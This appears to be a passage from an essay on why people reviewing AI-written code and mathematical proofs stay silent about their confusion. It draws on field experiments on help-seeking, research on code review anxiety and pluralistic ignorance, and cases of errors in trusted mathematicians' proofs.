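|---|---|---|
| Clues set at random | 20.9% | 7.3% |
| Clues tied to the score | 9.4% | 18.2% |

When scores were private, tying the clues to ability cut the rate of asking from 20.9% to 9.4% (p = 0.04). The comparison holds the seekers' scores and the number of clues on offer fixed, so they had as much to gain from asking in either case. Those who were put off asking gave up a better chance at a day's wage, apparently to avoid looking as if they had scored badly on a puzzle test.

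The villages with random clues help isolate shame, because a visit there revealed nothing about ability, and advisers who knew the score had no need to infer ability from a visit. Revealing the score still cut asking by 65%, although the evidence is weaker (p = 0.08).

That is a bigger fall than the 55%, yet Chandrasekhar and colleagues conclude that signalling is the stronger force overall. This is because revealing a low score leaves the adviser in no doubt, whereas a visit is only weak evidence of one. From the rates at which high and low scorers asked, they calculate that a visit should lower the probability of a high score from 53% to 41%. They estimate that, for the same change in the adviser's opinion, signalling matters about eight times as much as shame. The ratio depends on the form they assumed for the model, so I wouldn't rely on the exact number.

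The shame explanation doesn't fit well with the results from villages where clues depended on the seeker's score and advisers knew that score. Shame should have kept seekers away, since advisers knew they had done badly, but they asked nearly as often as seekers in the villages with random clues and private scores. Chandrasekhar and colleagues tentatively suggest that refusing to ask looks proud when an adviser can see that you need help. If so, a team might get more questions by making a reviewer's need for help obvious in advance, for instance with a note on the pull request that the reviewer has never worked on the payment code.

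The balance also depended on how close the pair were. Between people who were not friends, tying clues to ability cut asking by 13.9 percentage points from a base of 18.2%, while between friends it made no detectable difference. The estimated effect of shame was largest between close pairs. Revealing the score cut asking between members of the same caste by 16.3 points from a base of 20.1%, a relative fall of 81%. This pattern is plausible because friends have less left to learn about each other's ability and may care more about the encounter. But the estimates of shame are rough (p = 0.057 for the same caste and 0.26 for friends), and those for distant pairs are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

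Colleagues on a settled team resemble the close pairs, and strangers on an open-source project resemble the distant ones, so shame should matter more on the team and the signalling cost should matter more on the open-source project. But the villagers asked in person, while a review comment is often visible to the whole project and stays in its history, which probably raises the signalling cost. Asking questions is part of a reviewer's job, though, so a reviewer needs less excuse to ask one.

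### When everyone has had the explanation

Giving people more information can make them more embarrassed to ask about it. In November 2016, the Indian government abruptly withdrew all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, which made up 86% of the currency by value, and then changed the rules more than fifty times in seven weeks. *When Less Is More* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers distributed pamphlets of the official rules in 225 villages in Odisha, in eastern India.

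In each village, the researchers gave a pamphlet either to every household or to only five. In some villages, they also told the whole village who had received one. About three days later, they asked villagers how many people they had discussed the subject with and tested their knowledge of the rules. They then offered them a choice between an old 500-rupee note, which people could still deposit at a bank, and a promise of 200 rupees in cash or lentils. Almost anyone who understood the rules should have taken the note.

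| Who got a pamphlet | Announced? | Conversations per person | Knowledge score | Chose the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five households | No | 0.63 | 57% | 5.9% |
| Five households | Yes | 1.27 | 60% | 10.7% |
| Every household | No | 1.34 | 59% | 12.7% |
| Every household | Yes | 0.49 | 57% | 6.6% |

When every household had a pamphlet, announcing that they all had one cut conversations by 63% and roughly halved the share who chose the note. Knowledge also fell slightly, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Informing five households openly worked about as well as informing everybody without announcing it.

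Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the embarrassment of asking. If everyone knows you received the rules, a question shows that you didn't understand them or didn't bother to read them, whereas asking is natural if everyone knows you received nothing. In interviews with 102 people in Karnataka in 2018, 80% said someone who asked about the policy that December would seem unintelligent, and 85% said they had held back from asking for fear of being judged.

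The announcement cut conversations by 1.4 per person when the pamphlet contained two facts, and by a statistically insignificant 0.3 when it contained twenty-four. The signalling explanation fits this pattern better, because it is more embarrassing to be confused by two facts than by twenty-four. If villagers had talked less simply because their neighbours had the same pamphlet and there was no news to pass on, the long pamphlet should have reduced conversation as much as the short one. The evidence for the difference is only moderate, however (p = 0.08), and the experiment measured how much people talked, not whether they asked questions. In most of the conversations, the subject came up while people were discussing something else, and the fall in conversations that people started on purpose was not statistically significant by itself.

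These results suggest a risk in attaching an AI-written explanation to every change. Everyone on the project can see that the reviewer received it. If it is short and easy to read, a reviewer who says "I don't understand" is admitting that they couldn't follow a simple explanation, rather than pointing out that nobody explained the change. The explanation will answer some questions, but reviewers may become less willing to ask the ones it leaves open.

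This is an inference from villages to software teams, and a team could test it by attaching explanations to a random half of its changes. It would have to measure both how many questions reviewers asked and how well they understood each change, because a good explanation also reduces the number of questions. If the risk is real, an explanation that lists what it leaves out might help, since nobody looks foolish for asking about something on that list. A team could also openly brief one person on each change and tell the others to take their questions to that person, as with the five households.

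### Whether people think less of those who ask

The village experiments show that people behave as if asking questions damages their reputation, but they don't establish that the damage is real. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculated how much a visit ought to change an adviser's opinion, rather than asking the advisers what they thought.

Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer (2015), in *Smart People Ask for (My) Advice*, found that people fear they will look incompetent if they seek advice, but that others judge advice seekers to be more competent than people who don't ask. In one of their experiments, 170 people worked on a brainteaser and exchanged messages with an anonymous partner (Florida Tech, *Seek Advice!*). The partner's message ended with either a request for advice or a hope that the task had gone well (Scientific American, *Asking Advice Makes a Good Impression*). Participants who were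 asked for advice rated their partner as more competent. The researchers' explanation is that being asked makes people feel clever, so they conclude that the person who asked has good judgment.

In an interview with Entrepreneur, Brooks said that the effect appears when the task is difficult and the adviser considers themselves an expert, at least compared with the person asking. Asking about easy topics neither raised nor lowered the asker's ratings. But people who were asked about subjects they knew nothing about thought less of the asker, as Government Executive (2015) reports.

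A reviewer who asks a human author about difficult code they wrote meets these conditions fairly well. With AI work, the person who prompted the agent may not know the answer either. The question then exposes both people's ignorance and is unlikely to flatter either of them. Flattery also works only on the person asked, so it doesn't improve what other readers of the comment think of the reviewer.

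A reviewer who says "I can't follow this function" admits that they can't yet do what the team asked them to do, while someone who asks "Do you have any advice?" doesn't admit to any particular failure. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people exaggerate the harm of asking in general, but weaker evidence that reporting confusion is harmless. Even if it is harmless, reviewers who expect it to hurt them will still keep quiet.

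### Anxiety about code review

Research suggests that many developers do fear being judged. *Understanding and Mitigating Code Review Anxiety* (Lee and Hicks, 2024) examines anxiety about giving and receiving reviews, and describes how it leads developers to put reviews off or engage with them less. Lee, a clinical psychologist, defines code review anxiety as fear of judgment, criticism and negative evaluation. She lists skimming and "rubber stamping" among the ways anxious developers avoid reviews, and both would produce silent approvals.

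*Using Clinical Science to Tackle Code Review Anxiety* (Lee, 2024) presents a model in which anxiety is worse in people who overestimate how likely a bad outcome is, overestimate how much it would harm them, or doubt that they can cope with the anxiety itself. Anxiety in turn predicts avoidance. The links are moderate, with path coefficients between 0.27 and 0.42 in absolute value. People who overestimate the harm of looking foolish are overestimating what economists call the signalling cost.

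The developers in the sample had between 1 and 65 years of experience, and Lee stresses that anyone can have this anxiety. This is a little surprising if the anxiety comes from fear that a question will signal low ability, because people with an established reputation should have less to lose. Shame may explain part of it. In another talk, *Code Review Anxiety*, Lee (2024) quotes a staff engineer who felt ashamed of freezing at such a task after so many years. Colleagues may also still be unsure of an experienced developer's ability in an unfamiliar part of the code, and agents now make it easy to change such code.

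Lee and Hicks ran a randomised trial with 59 developers who had code review anxiety, comparing a single online workshop with a waiting list. The workshop taught participants to recognise their anxiety, calm its physical symptoms, question thoughts such as "they think I'm stupid", and take part in reviews instead of avoiding them. Compared with the waiting list, it reduced anxiety and increased both self-compassion and confidence in managing the anxiety.

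These results are encouraging, but they are self-reported feelings, and people who have just attended a workshop may expect to feel better. A trial aimed at reviewers who silently approve work they don't understand would need to count how often they admit confusion afterwards. The workshop might also help less where the fear is accurate, such as when a manager marks people down for basic questions.

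### Asking a machine instead

Another way to reduce embarrassment is to let people ask in private. In a 1988 study of students by the psychologists Karabenick and Knapp, those struggling most were less likely to seek help than those struggling moderately. In another of their studies that year, students could choose between help from a person and automated help from a computer, and the computer's privacy encouraged them to seek help when they were likely to fail. A later experiment, *Overcoming The Help-Seeker's Dilemma*, set people up to fail at work tasks and let them request help through a computer. Greater anonymity led them to ask sooner, according to *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, a review of the field by Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026).

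Engineers now have a private source of help that can discuss the code in front of them. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Of those surveyed, 42% used its model, Claude, every day to understand existing code. Interviewees said they now went to Claude first with questions they used to ask colleagues, and one said, "More junior people don't come to me with questions as often." Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* advises engineers who want context on a change to ask Claude instead of the author, because Claude has assisted with all of the team's pull requests and knowing who made a change is no longer enough.

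Anthropic sells the product and its staff adopted it unusually early, but some evidence comes from elsewhere. Chow and colleagues asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing a task with or without AI, then rate how likely they would be to seek a colleague's help afterwards. They said they would be less likely to do so after working with AI, especially on brainstorming. These are stated intentions about imaginary situations, and the experiment didn't test whether avoiding embarrassment was the reason. People may also ask colleagues less because the AI has already answered the question.

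Private help could improve review considerably. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 2.1% of approved changes were flawed when reviewers noticed half of their confusion and reported it. Suppose they instead ask an AI about the 200 changes they know they don't understand, and its explanations help them really understand 150. They then approve 970 changes with the same flaw rate of 2.1%, and the team has no reports to deal with.

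This assumes that the explanations are as good for flawed changes as for sound ones. An agent that misunderstood the bank's rules when writing the retry code may repeat the misunderstanding when explaining it. If the explanations satisfy the reviewers but never help them catch a flaw in those 200 changes, the flaw rate is 2.7%, the same as if the reviewers had silently approved the changes. The reviewers would also be less able to report their confusion, because they would no longer know they were confused.

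When a reviewer gets a good answer in private, nobody else sees the confusion. The author doesn't learn that the code is hard to follow, the next reviewer has to ask the same question, and other confused colleagues don't find out that they are not alone. On Anthropic's Claude Code team, working mainly with agents began to feel lonely, and the team introduced pair-programming lunches, according to Fortune (2026). The engineering head, Fung, said she learned something every time she watched someone work. Such lunches might lead engineers to ask some of these questions openly, though only the people in the room would benefit.

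A team could make questions to the AI visible to everyone. Chow and colleagues found that people were more willing to seek help from colleagues in scenarios where they had used AI in a shared workspace, so visibility does not necessarily discourage asking. But they did not test whether people ask an AI fewer basic questions when their colleagues can read them. Reviewers who turned to the AI for privacy might stop asking it too.

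## Pluralistic ignorance and the misreading of silence

Suppose six engineers meet to review an agent's rewrite of an online shop's payment code. The engineer who prompted the agent explains it for twenty minutes and asks if there are any questions. The other five are lost, but nobody speaks because asking would be embarrassing. Each of the five sees four calm colleagues and concludes that they understood. Asking now seems even more embarrassing, because each of them thinks they are the only one who is lost.

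*Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which people behave alike but each believes that the others' behaviour reflects a private view different from their own. The psychologist Floyd Allport and his student Daniel Katz introduced the term in 1931. Miller and McFarland (1991), in *When Social Comparison Goes Awry*, describe it in lecture halls. They find it surprising that confused students, who know why their own hands are down, take everyone else's silence for understanding, though the silence itself does not surprise them.

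### Defining it

The philosophers Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen (2014), in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, give four conditions. Let P be a claim such as "this change is hard to follow". A group is in a state of pluralistic ignorance when its members:

1. all privately believe P;
2. all believe that everyone else believes the opposite;
3. all act as if they believed the opposite themselves;
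4. all take the others' actions as strong evidence of what the others believe.

A reply to them, *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2018), adds to the third condition that people hide their belief because they think showing it could hurt their standing with the group. For example, many prison officers feel some sympathy for inmates but act cold, partly because they fear other officers would reject them. Without this addition, the definition doesn't explain why a group keeps up a habit that its members dislike.

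The fourth condition rules out many ordinary mistakes. Bjerring and colleagues imagine fifty new students who all dislike drinking. Each concludes from a welcome pack full of party invitations that the other forty-nine enjoy it. They are wrong about each other, but they haven't yet seen anyone drink, so nobody's behaviour has misled them. Similarly, engineers who have never reviewed anything together might assume from job titles that the others understand the payment code.

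Real teams will rarely meet the conditions exactly, since they require *everyone* to be confused. If two of the five engineers followed the explanation, the other three still overestimate how well the group understood it. Miller's later review of the field, *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), covers this case by defining pluralistic ignorance more loosely, as members of a group systematically misjudging their peers. But a confused reviewer who correctly believes that everyone else understood isn't misjudging anyone, and has only the embarrassment to deal with.

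### Conformity, bystanders and uncertainty

Pluralistic ignorance usually leads to conformity, but people can also conform while knowing what the others think. Suppose two reviewers want the shop to try each card ten times, and a third, who knows this, prefers three attempts but approves to avoid an argument. Telling the third reviewer what the others think would change nothing, but learning each other's views could change a lot for the five engineers in the meeting, who are conforming to a view that none of them holds.

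The bystander effect is the finding that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. The psychologists Latané and Darley attributed it partly to pluralistic ignorance: each bystander tries to look calm while working out what to do, and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Bystanders may also hold back because they expect somebody else to act. A reviewer who skims a change because the security team will look at it later does the same, even if they have no opinion about who understood it.

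A reviewer may also not know whether the others followed. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* treats this as different from pluralistic ignorance, because such a reviewer has no false belief to correct. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* likewise describes a group in pluralistic ignorance as "confidently mistaken" rather than unsure. An unsure reviewer might still keep quiet, since even a moderate chance of being the only confused person in the room can deter someone from speaking up. But they should be easier to persuade, because they aren't already convinced that they are alone.

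### Three experiments on not asking for help

People in this situation know that they are hiding their own confusion, but they don't suspect the others of hiding theirs. Miller and McFarland argue that this is because people think they are more easily embarrassed than others, an explanation they tested in three experiments published in 1987.

In the first study, participants rated themselves and the average other person on a series of traits. They rated themselves higher than the average other person on traits that hold people back socially, such as being bashful, hesitant or self-conscious.

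In the second, each participant could go to the experimenter and ask for help with an assignment they found confusing, which would be useful but potentially embarrassing. They tended not to ask, and they overestimated the percentage of other participants who would. They already believed that other people were bolder. They hadn't misread anybody's silence, because they had faced the choice individually.

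The third experiment put groups of people in the same position. Confused participants who admitted that they hadn't asked for fear of embarrassment thought the others hadn't asked because they weren't confused. This is what one would expect from the second experiment, since if you think a confused person would probably ask, you will think a person who doesn't ask probably isn't confused.

The experiments support the explanation fairly directly, though people aren't always right about their own motives. Some participants may also have had a more ordinary reason to think the others understood, since assignments usually make sense to most people who receive them. And the participants had to approach an experimenter, whereas reviewers often know each other well. A reviewer who has seen a senior colleague ask basic questions every week has good reason to assume that colleague understands when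 they stay silent.

Miller describes a second mechanism, the *illusion of transparency*, which is the tendency to overestimate how much of our inner state other people can see. In experiments by other psychologists, people overestimated how easily others could see their anxiety, detect their lies, and notice their disgust at a foul drink. An engineer who is lost in the payment meeting may think that it shows, see that nobody else looks lost, and infer that nobody else is.

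### Whether the mistake is a reasonable one

Philosophers disagree about whether these engineers are reasoning badly or just have misleading evidence. An engineer in the meeting could reason as follows:

1. I find this code hard to follow, but I am acting as if I understood it.
2. The others could be doing the same.
3. So I can't conclude from their silence that they understood.

Bjerring and colleagues accept that a rational person would think of this, but argue that it can still be rational to set it aside, because behaviour is normally a good guide to belief and nothing the engineer can see suggests that the others are pretending. What people observe of the group then outweighs what they know about themselves. They make an exception for cases like "The Emperor's New Clothes", where everyone can plainly see that the emperor is naked, so his subjects have good reason to doubt that the praise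 is sincere. Confusion about code seems different, because a colleague may well understand something that you don't.

*The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* objects that this is the wrong sort of comparison. If a table looks red and a shop assistant tells you that a red light is shining on it, you stop treating the table's appearance as evidence of its colour, rather than weighing the assistant's word against your eyes. The paper applies this to a dictator's adviser who praises a bad policy out of fear and hears twenty-nine other advisers praise it too. The others would praise it whatever they believed, so their praise is worthless as evidence.

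Classrooms are less extreme, and some confused students probably would risk embarrassment to learn something. According to the paper, a student there has no strong reason to think the silence is misleading, but a serious possibility that it is should be enough to stop the student forming a view about whether the others understood. In the same way, a notice saying "this store sometimes uses coloured lighting" is enough to make you suspend judgement about the table's colour.

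The students could argue from Miller and McFarland's findings that someone who is unusually easy to embarrass learns little about other people from their own pretence. But according to the paper, students can feel only their own fear, so they can't know by introspection that they are more afraid than others.

I think a little arithmetic makes the disagreement clearer. Let *q* be the probability that a given colleague is confused, as judged before seeing how they behave, and let *s* be the probability that a confused colleague stays silent. Assume that colleagues who understand always stay silent. After a colleague has stayed silent, the probability that they are confused is

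*qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*)

If confused people always stay silent, *s* is 1 and the probability is still *q*, so silence is uninformative, as in the dictator's cabinet. If confused people usually speak up, *s* is low and silence is good evidence of understanding. The engineers in the meeting know that they are staying silent themselves, but they behave as if *s* were low for everyone else.

The table shows the chance that at least one of five silent colleagues is confused, assuming each one's confusion is independent of the others'.

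| | A confused colleague stays silent 20% of the time | A confused colleague stays silent 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 20% | 22% | 60% |
| *q* = 50% | 60% | 95% |

In the top left cell, the chance that any particular colleague is confused is only about 5%, so Bjerring and colleagues would be right that silence is good evidence. In the other cells, it is more likely than not that somebody else is confused too, so "I am the only one" is a bad inference. The figures would be lower if colleagues tended to be confused by the same things, but then the reviewer's own confusion would be a reason to raise *q*.

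Some evidence would make it reasonable, even for a careful reasoner, to believe that everyone else understood. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* gives the example of an instructor who seems sincere in believing that a topic is easy and falsely says that every previous student understood it. A pull request description that calls a difficult rewrite "a simple cleanup" could have the same effect. A reviewer who trusts the description has a reason to think that the other reviewers followed the change and to see themselves as slow.

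People seem able to reason about others' pretence when they are outside the group. In one experiment in *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, participants predicted how people who preferred a blue design would vote and what they would privately think. In a condition involving popularity, participants expected these people to vote publicly for the yellow design while still preferring blue. When the situation was anonymous, participants expected them to vote for blue. So people may understand that votes can be insincere and still overlook this when they are part of the group.

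### Three review settings

The live meeting fits the definition well. Everyone sees the others stay silent at the same moment, and each silence makes the next person's question look more foolish. In a seminar on an AI-written proof, every mathematician in the room could likewise stop following at the second lemma and say nothing.

When a pull request already shows two approvals, the third reviewer infers that two people understood the change and feels that a basic question would reveal their own confusion. But the first reviewer saw no approvals, so pluralistic ignorance can't explain their silence. Perhaps they were embarrassed or in a hurry, or didn't notice that they were confused. Their approval then misleads the second reviewer, and both approvals mislead the third. Hiding earlier votes until each reviewer has decided would remove this source of misleading evidence.

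The illusion of transparency can make this worse. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* reports that people who try to hint at a negative opinion without causing trouble tend to overestimate how clear the hint is. For example, managers think their criticism is clearer than it is, but don't make the same mistake about their praise. A reviewer who writes "looks fine, I think" may feel that they have put their doubts on record, but the next reviewer probably just sees an approval.

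A lone reviewer who sees nobody else's reaction can't misread anyone's silence. If they approve code they know they don't understand, there must be another reason, such as reluctance to ask the author. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* suggests that a single bystander would tend to assume that others would share their alarm, because people generally expect others to think as they do. A lone reviewer might likewise assume that anyone would find the code confusing.

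They might also assume the opposite, if the project's history is full of confident comments from a few prominent engineers. Sociologists have used "pluralistic ignorance" for something similar in large groups, where people judge the whole group by its most visible members. Under Bjerring and colleagues' definition, this would count only if the group's members had hidden their own confusion and were judging each other by that behaviour. In either case, this change has no other reviewers, so nobody else's reaction to it has misled the reviewer, and revealing other reviewers' opinions can't help.

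AI work often has only one reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who started an agent is often the only person who examines its pull request. A journal referee who writes a report without seeing the other referees' reports is in much the same position. Pluralistic ignorance therefore leaves a large part of the silent approval of AI work unexplained, even if it explains what happens in meetings.

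The evidence that pluralistic ignorance affects reviewers is indirect. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, lists ten domains in which researchers have documented it among people, including education, workplaces and technology. Its examples include class participation, overwork and data privacy, but not the review of code or proofs. The case for applying the idea to reviewers depends on how closely a review meeting resembles a lecture.

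A team could easily measure pluralistic ignorance. After a walkthrough, each person would answer two questions in private: "Was there an important part you didn't follow?" and "How many of the others do you think had such a part?" If three out of five say yes to the first question but the average guess is that one other person did, the team is underestimating how many of its members were confused. For pull requests, the team could show earlier approvals to a random half of the later reviewers. If those reviewers give lower estimates of how many colleagues were confused than the other half does, the visible approvals are probably responsible.

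### Telling people about the misreading

If people stay silent because they think they are alone, telling them they aren't should help. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tried this at Princeton University, where most students in earlier surveys were less comfortable with campus drinking than they thought their peers were.

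In their second week on campus, 452 new students watched a seven-minute video of social scenes involving alcohol and then had a twenty-minute discussion led by an older student. In some groups, the leader told the students about the surveys, and they discussed why students misjudge each other. The other groups discussed how to make responsible decisions about drinking. Four to six months later, 143 of the students reported how much they drank.

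The students who had learned about the misperception reported 3.10 drinks a week, and the others reported 5.05 (p = 0.05). About a fifth of each group didn't drink at all, so the difference came from drinkers drinking less, not from more students abstaining.

On a scale from 1 to 11, the students had initially rated their own comfort with campus drinking at 6.98 and the average student's at 7.76. By the follow-up, this gap had shrunk from 0.78 to 0.25, but it had shrunk about equally in both conditions, so a smaller gap doesn't explain why the discussion of the misperception worked. The conditions differed in how social fear affected drinking. Among students who had discussed personal decisions, those who greatly feared other people's judgement drank more than average whether or not they thought their peers were more comfortable with drinking than they were. Less fearful students drank less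 when they thought their peers were more comfortable. Among students who had learned about the misperception, the fearful ones behaved like the less fearful ones.

Schroeder and Prentice suggest the students had learned that opinions varied, so they no longer felt like outliers. If this carries over to review, a confused engineer only has to believe that being confused wouldn't make them the odd one out, not that most colleagues are confused too.

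This result is not strong evidence, for several reasons. The students reported their own drinking. Every group had a discussion, so the study cannot rule out that talking about personal decisions increased drinking. The researchers also assigned whole residential groups to each discussion but analysed the students as individuals. Students who live together may influence each other's drinking, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than a p-value of 0.05 implies. A later experiment, *Uncovering Pluralistic Ignorance to Change Men’s Communal Self-descriptions, Attitudes, and Behavioral Intentions*, gave men articles about other men's norms and found changes in how much they intended to hide their own communal behaviour. It left open whether such articles correct people's beliefs about their peers, and how long the effects last.

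Bjerring and colleagues also doubt that a general warning is enough, because a rational reviewer already knows that others might be pretending and needs evidence that they are. So a review team should probably start with an anonymous survey of its own recent approvals, using the two questions above, and then discuss the gap between what people experienced and what they guessed. Some of Schroeder and Prentice's discussion questions would need little editing. How might a page of green ticks lead you to believe that everyone understood? If you said that you couldn't follow a change, what would happen, and would anyone else who couldn't follow it say so?

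The team should be careful about which fact it publicises. Schroeder and Prentice distinguish what people do from what they approve of. "Most of us have approved code we didn't understand" describes what people do, and publicising it might make silent approval look normal. Reviewers would have a reason to speak if they learned that their colleagues approve of questions, for example from the statement "Most of us were glad when somebody asked". The survey would need a third question to find out whether that statement is true.

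Timing probably matters too. Schroeder and Prentice chose new students because they hadn't yet settled into drinking habits, and the equivalent might be a team just starting to use coding agents. One discussion may not be enough if the reviewers keep changing. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which people who have learned to speak up in one group fall silent again when they join the next, because everyone at first sees nobody else speaking. An open-source project, where strangers meet on each pull request, would need some reminder on the review page.

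The survey could also show that most of the silent reviewers did understand the code. If four of the five engineers understood the payment code, the fifth would learn from the published result that they were the only one who didn't, and might be even less willing to ask next time. The team should decide before running the survey how it will help that person, for instance by offering everyone a private walkthrough of any change.

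## Status and deference in the review of proofs and code

A reviewer's own status affects how much they lose by admitting confusion, and the author's status affects whether a confused reviewer blames the work or themselves. One effect can occur without the other. For example, a senior engineer may feel free to ask questions but still assume the fault is their own when a famous colleague's code makes no sense to them.

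Much of the evidence comes from mathematics, where reputations are strong and researchers have studied how people read each other's proofs.

### Whether juniors or seniors lose more by asking

In the economists' model described earlier, the harm to a reviewer's reputation from asking a question depends on how much it changes a colleague's opinion of them. Suppose able reviewers ask a certain basic question about 20% of the changes they review, and weak reviewers ask it about 40%. If a colleague thinks a newcomer is 50% likely to be able, that estimate falls to 33% if the newcomer asks and rises to 57% if they don't, a difference of 24 percentage points. For a senior reviewer who starts at 90%, the figures are 82% and 92%, a difference of only 10 points. The senior reviewer also has less reason for shame, because the colleague thinks well of them either way.

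This assumes that able seniors ask the question as often as able juniors do. If they ask it about only 2% of changes, the chance that a senior who asks is able falls from 90% to 31%, which is 63 points lower than if they had stayed silent. So seniors have less to lose by asking on a team that is used to hearing them ask, and possibly much more on a team that isn't. This is one reason it may help if leaders invite questions and ask some themselves.

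In the Karnataka villages, signalling concerns mattered mainly between people who were not friends, which suggests that they weigh more on newcomers, whose colleagues are still forming an opinion of them. But Lee found code review anxiety in developers with decades of experience, so seniority doesn't remove the problem. Neither study compared ranks directly. Researchers could do so by showing people the same review question, attributed at random to a junior or a senior engineer, and asking them to rate the person who asked it.

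Some very senior people admit doubt in public. Peter Scholze, who holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said of one of his own proofs that he still had "some small lingering doubts". Johan Commelin then led a team that verified the proof with only minor corrections, according to a presentation by the developers of the proof assistant Lean (Lean, 2026). The admission probably didn't harm Scholze's reputation, but a doctoral student who said the same about the main theorem of their thesis would have more to worry about. We only hear from the senior people who speak, though, and those who expect an admission to harm them presumably stay quiet.

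A senior reviewer who doesn't admit to being confused makes the review record more misleading than a junior reviewer who does the same. Colleagues give the senior reviewer's approval more weight, even though experienced reviewers may be confused about as often as others.

### Why reviewers blame themselves

When a referee can't follow a step in a proof, either the step is flawed or the referee is missing something. Assume that a flawed step always confuses this referee and a sound one does so 20% of the time. If 1% of a trusted author's steps are flawed, the chance that a confusing step is flawed is about 5%. If 20% of an unknown author's steps are flawed, the chance is about 56%. The referee is therefore right to think that they are probably missing something when the author is trusted, and that the step is probably flawed when the author is unknown.

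A trusted author's record gives the referee a good reason not to claim that the author made a mistake, but no reason to imply that the referee understood a confusing step. "I could not follow the proof of Lemma 3" is equally true whoever wrote the lemma. Saying so is also useful, because the steps that confuse the referee are about five times as likely to be flawed as the trusted author's steps in general. If referees keep quiet about these steps, nobody finds the flaws, and the author seems even more reliable to the next referee.

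Mathematicians seem to judge an argument partly by who wrote it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, which the researchers attributed to either fellow mathematicians or undergraduates. Their judgments of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. This isn't clear evidence of deference, because someone marking a student's work may want to see steps that a colleague could skip, to check that the student knows them.

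Mathematicians also rely on each other as readers. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) reports interviews with nine research mathematicians about how they read published proofs. Together with earlier work, the interviews suggested three strategies: appealing to the authority of other mathematicians who have read the proof, reading line by line, and reading in larger modules.

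Relying on other readers is sensible if they checked the proof themselves. Suppose five people read a proof with an error, and each has an independent 50% chance of catching it. The chance that all five miss it is about 3%. If only one of them checks and the other four trust that person, the chance of missing the error is 50%, even though five people appear to have checked the proof.

### What it means to accept a proof

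Even mathematicians who check a proof themselves may accept a step without knowing why it holds. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) observed eight mathematicians judging purported proofs. Besides formal reasoning, they used informal arguments and worked through examples. Examples can expose a false step, but if they all come out right, the reader learns that the step probably holds and may still not know why. Similarly, a code reviewer who relies on passing tests may learn that the code probably works without knowing why.

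Mathematicians can also disagree about whether a proof is valid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge an argument in undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Few of them can have found the argument too hard to understand, so they probably disagreed about how much a proof may leave out.

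The participants who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This makes sense, because a reader who rejects a proof can usually point to a fault, while a reader who accepts it has failed to find one. A journal or code host that records only the verdict doesn't record this difference in confidence, so an acceptance may mean anything from certainty to a feeling that the argument is probably fine.

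Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and knew that many colleagues might not share their view of these. So reviewers probably disagree most about work that doesn't look like what they are used to.

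### Errors in a trusted author's papers

In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, describes how one of his errors went unnoticed for years. In 1999 and 2000 he was lecturing at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on ideas from one of his papers, and Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake and that he couldn't save the lemma as stated. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published a corrected argument in 2006.

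Several groups of mathematicians had been studying the paper in seminars and using it in their work since 1993 without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky concluded that this happened because people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to check, comes from an author they trust, and looks like arguments they know to be correct.

We don't know how many of those readers were confused and blamed themselves, and how many thought they had followed the lemma. The resemblance to familiar arguments would tend to keep readers from noticing that they were confused, and trust in the author would make them dismiss any confusion they did notice. Some may not have been checking. Greiffenhagen, writing about how referees check correctness, distinguishes a referee's reading from that of a researcher looking for passages that might help their own work. A paper can therefore have many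 readers after publication and still get little additional checking.

Deligne had held a Fields Medal for two decades, so he risked little by stopping at a step he couldn't follow. But the error may have been found just because someone went through every step, so the case doesn't show that only eminent readers can find such errors.

Another of Voevodsky's errors lasted even longer. According to *The Reader Number*, an essay on AI and mathematics, he published a result in 1991 and another mathematician published a counterexample seven years later. The essay says Voevodsky read the counterexample, decided the other mathematician was mistaken, and found his own error only in 2013. Here somebody did speak up, with a much stronger objection than "I don't understand". But a counterexample doesn't identify the faulty step in a long proof, so a confident author can suspect the counterexample instead.

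### Referees who would not certify a proof

The referees of a proof of the Kepler conjecture did report that they couldn't fully check it. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced the proof in 1998. It consisted of a long text and a great deal of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, while most journals use one to three.

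The referees could not inspect all the code and data, which took up about three gigabytes. They ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step, and studied the assumptions on which the programs relied. They did most of this in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest. According to the journal editors' later account, quoted in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), the claims the referees tested were "essentially correct in every case", and the referees became strongly convinced that the approach was right. But the number of inequalities and the tangled structure of the proof made it hard for people to check every step reliably.

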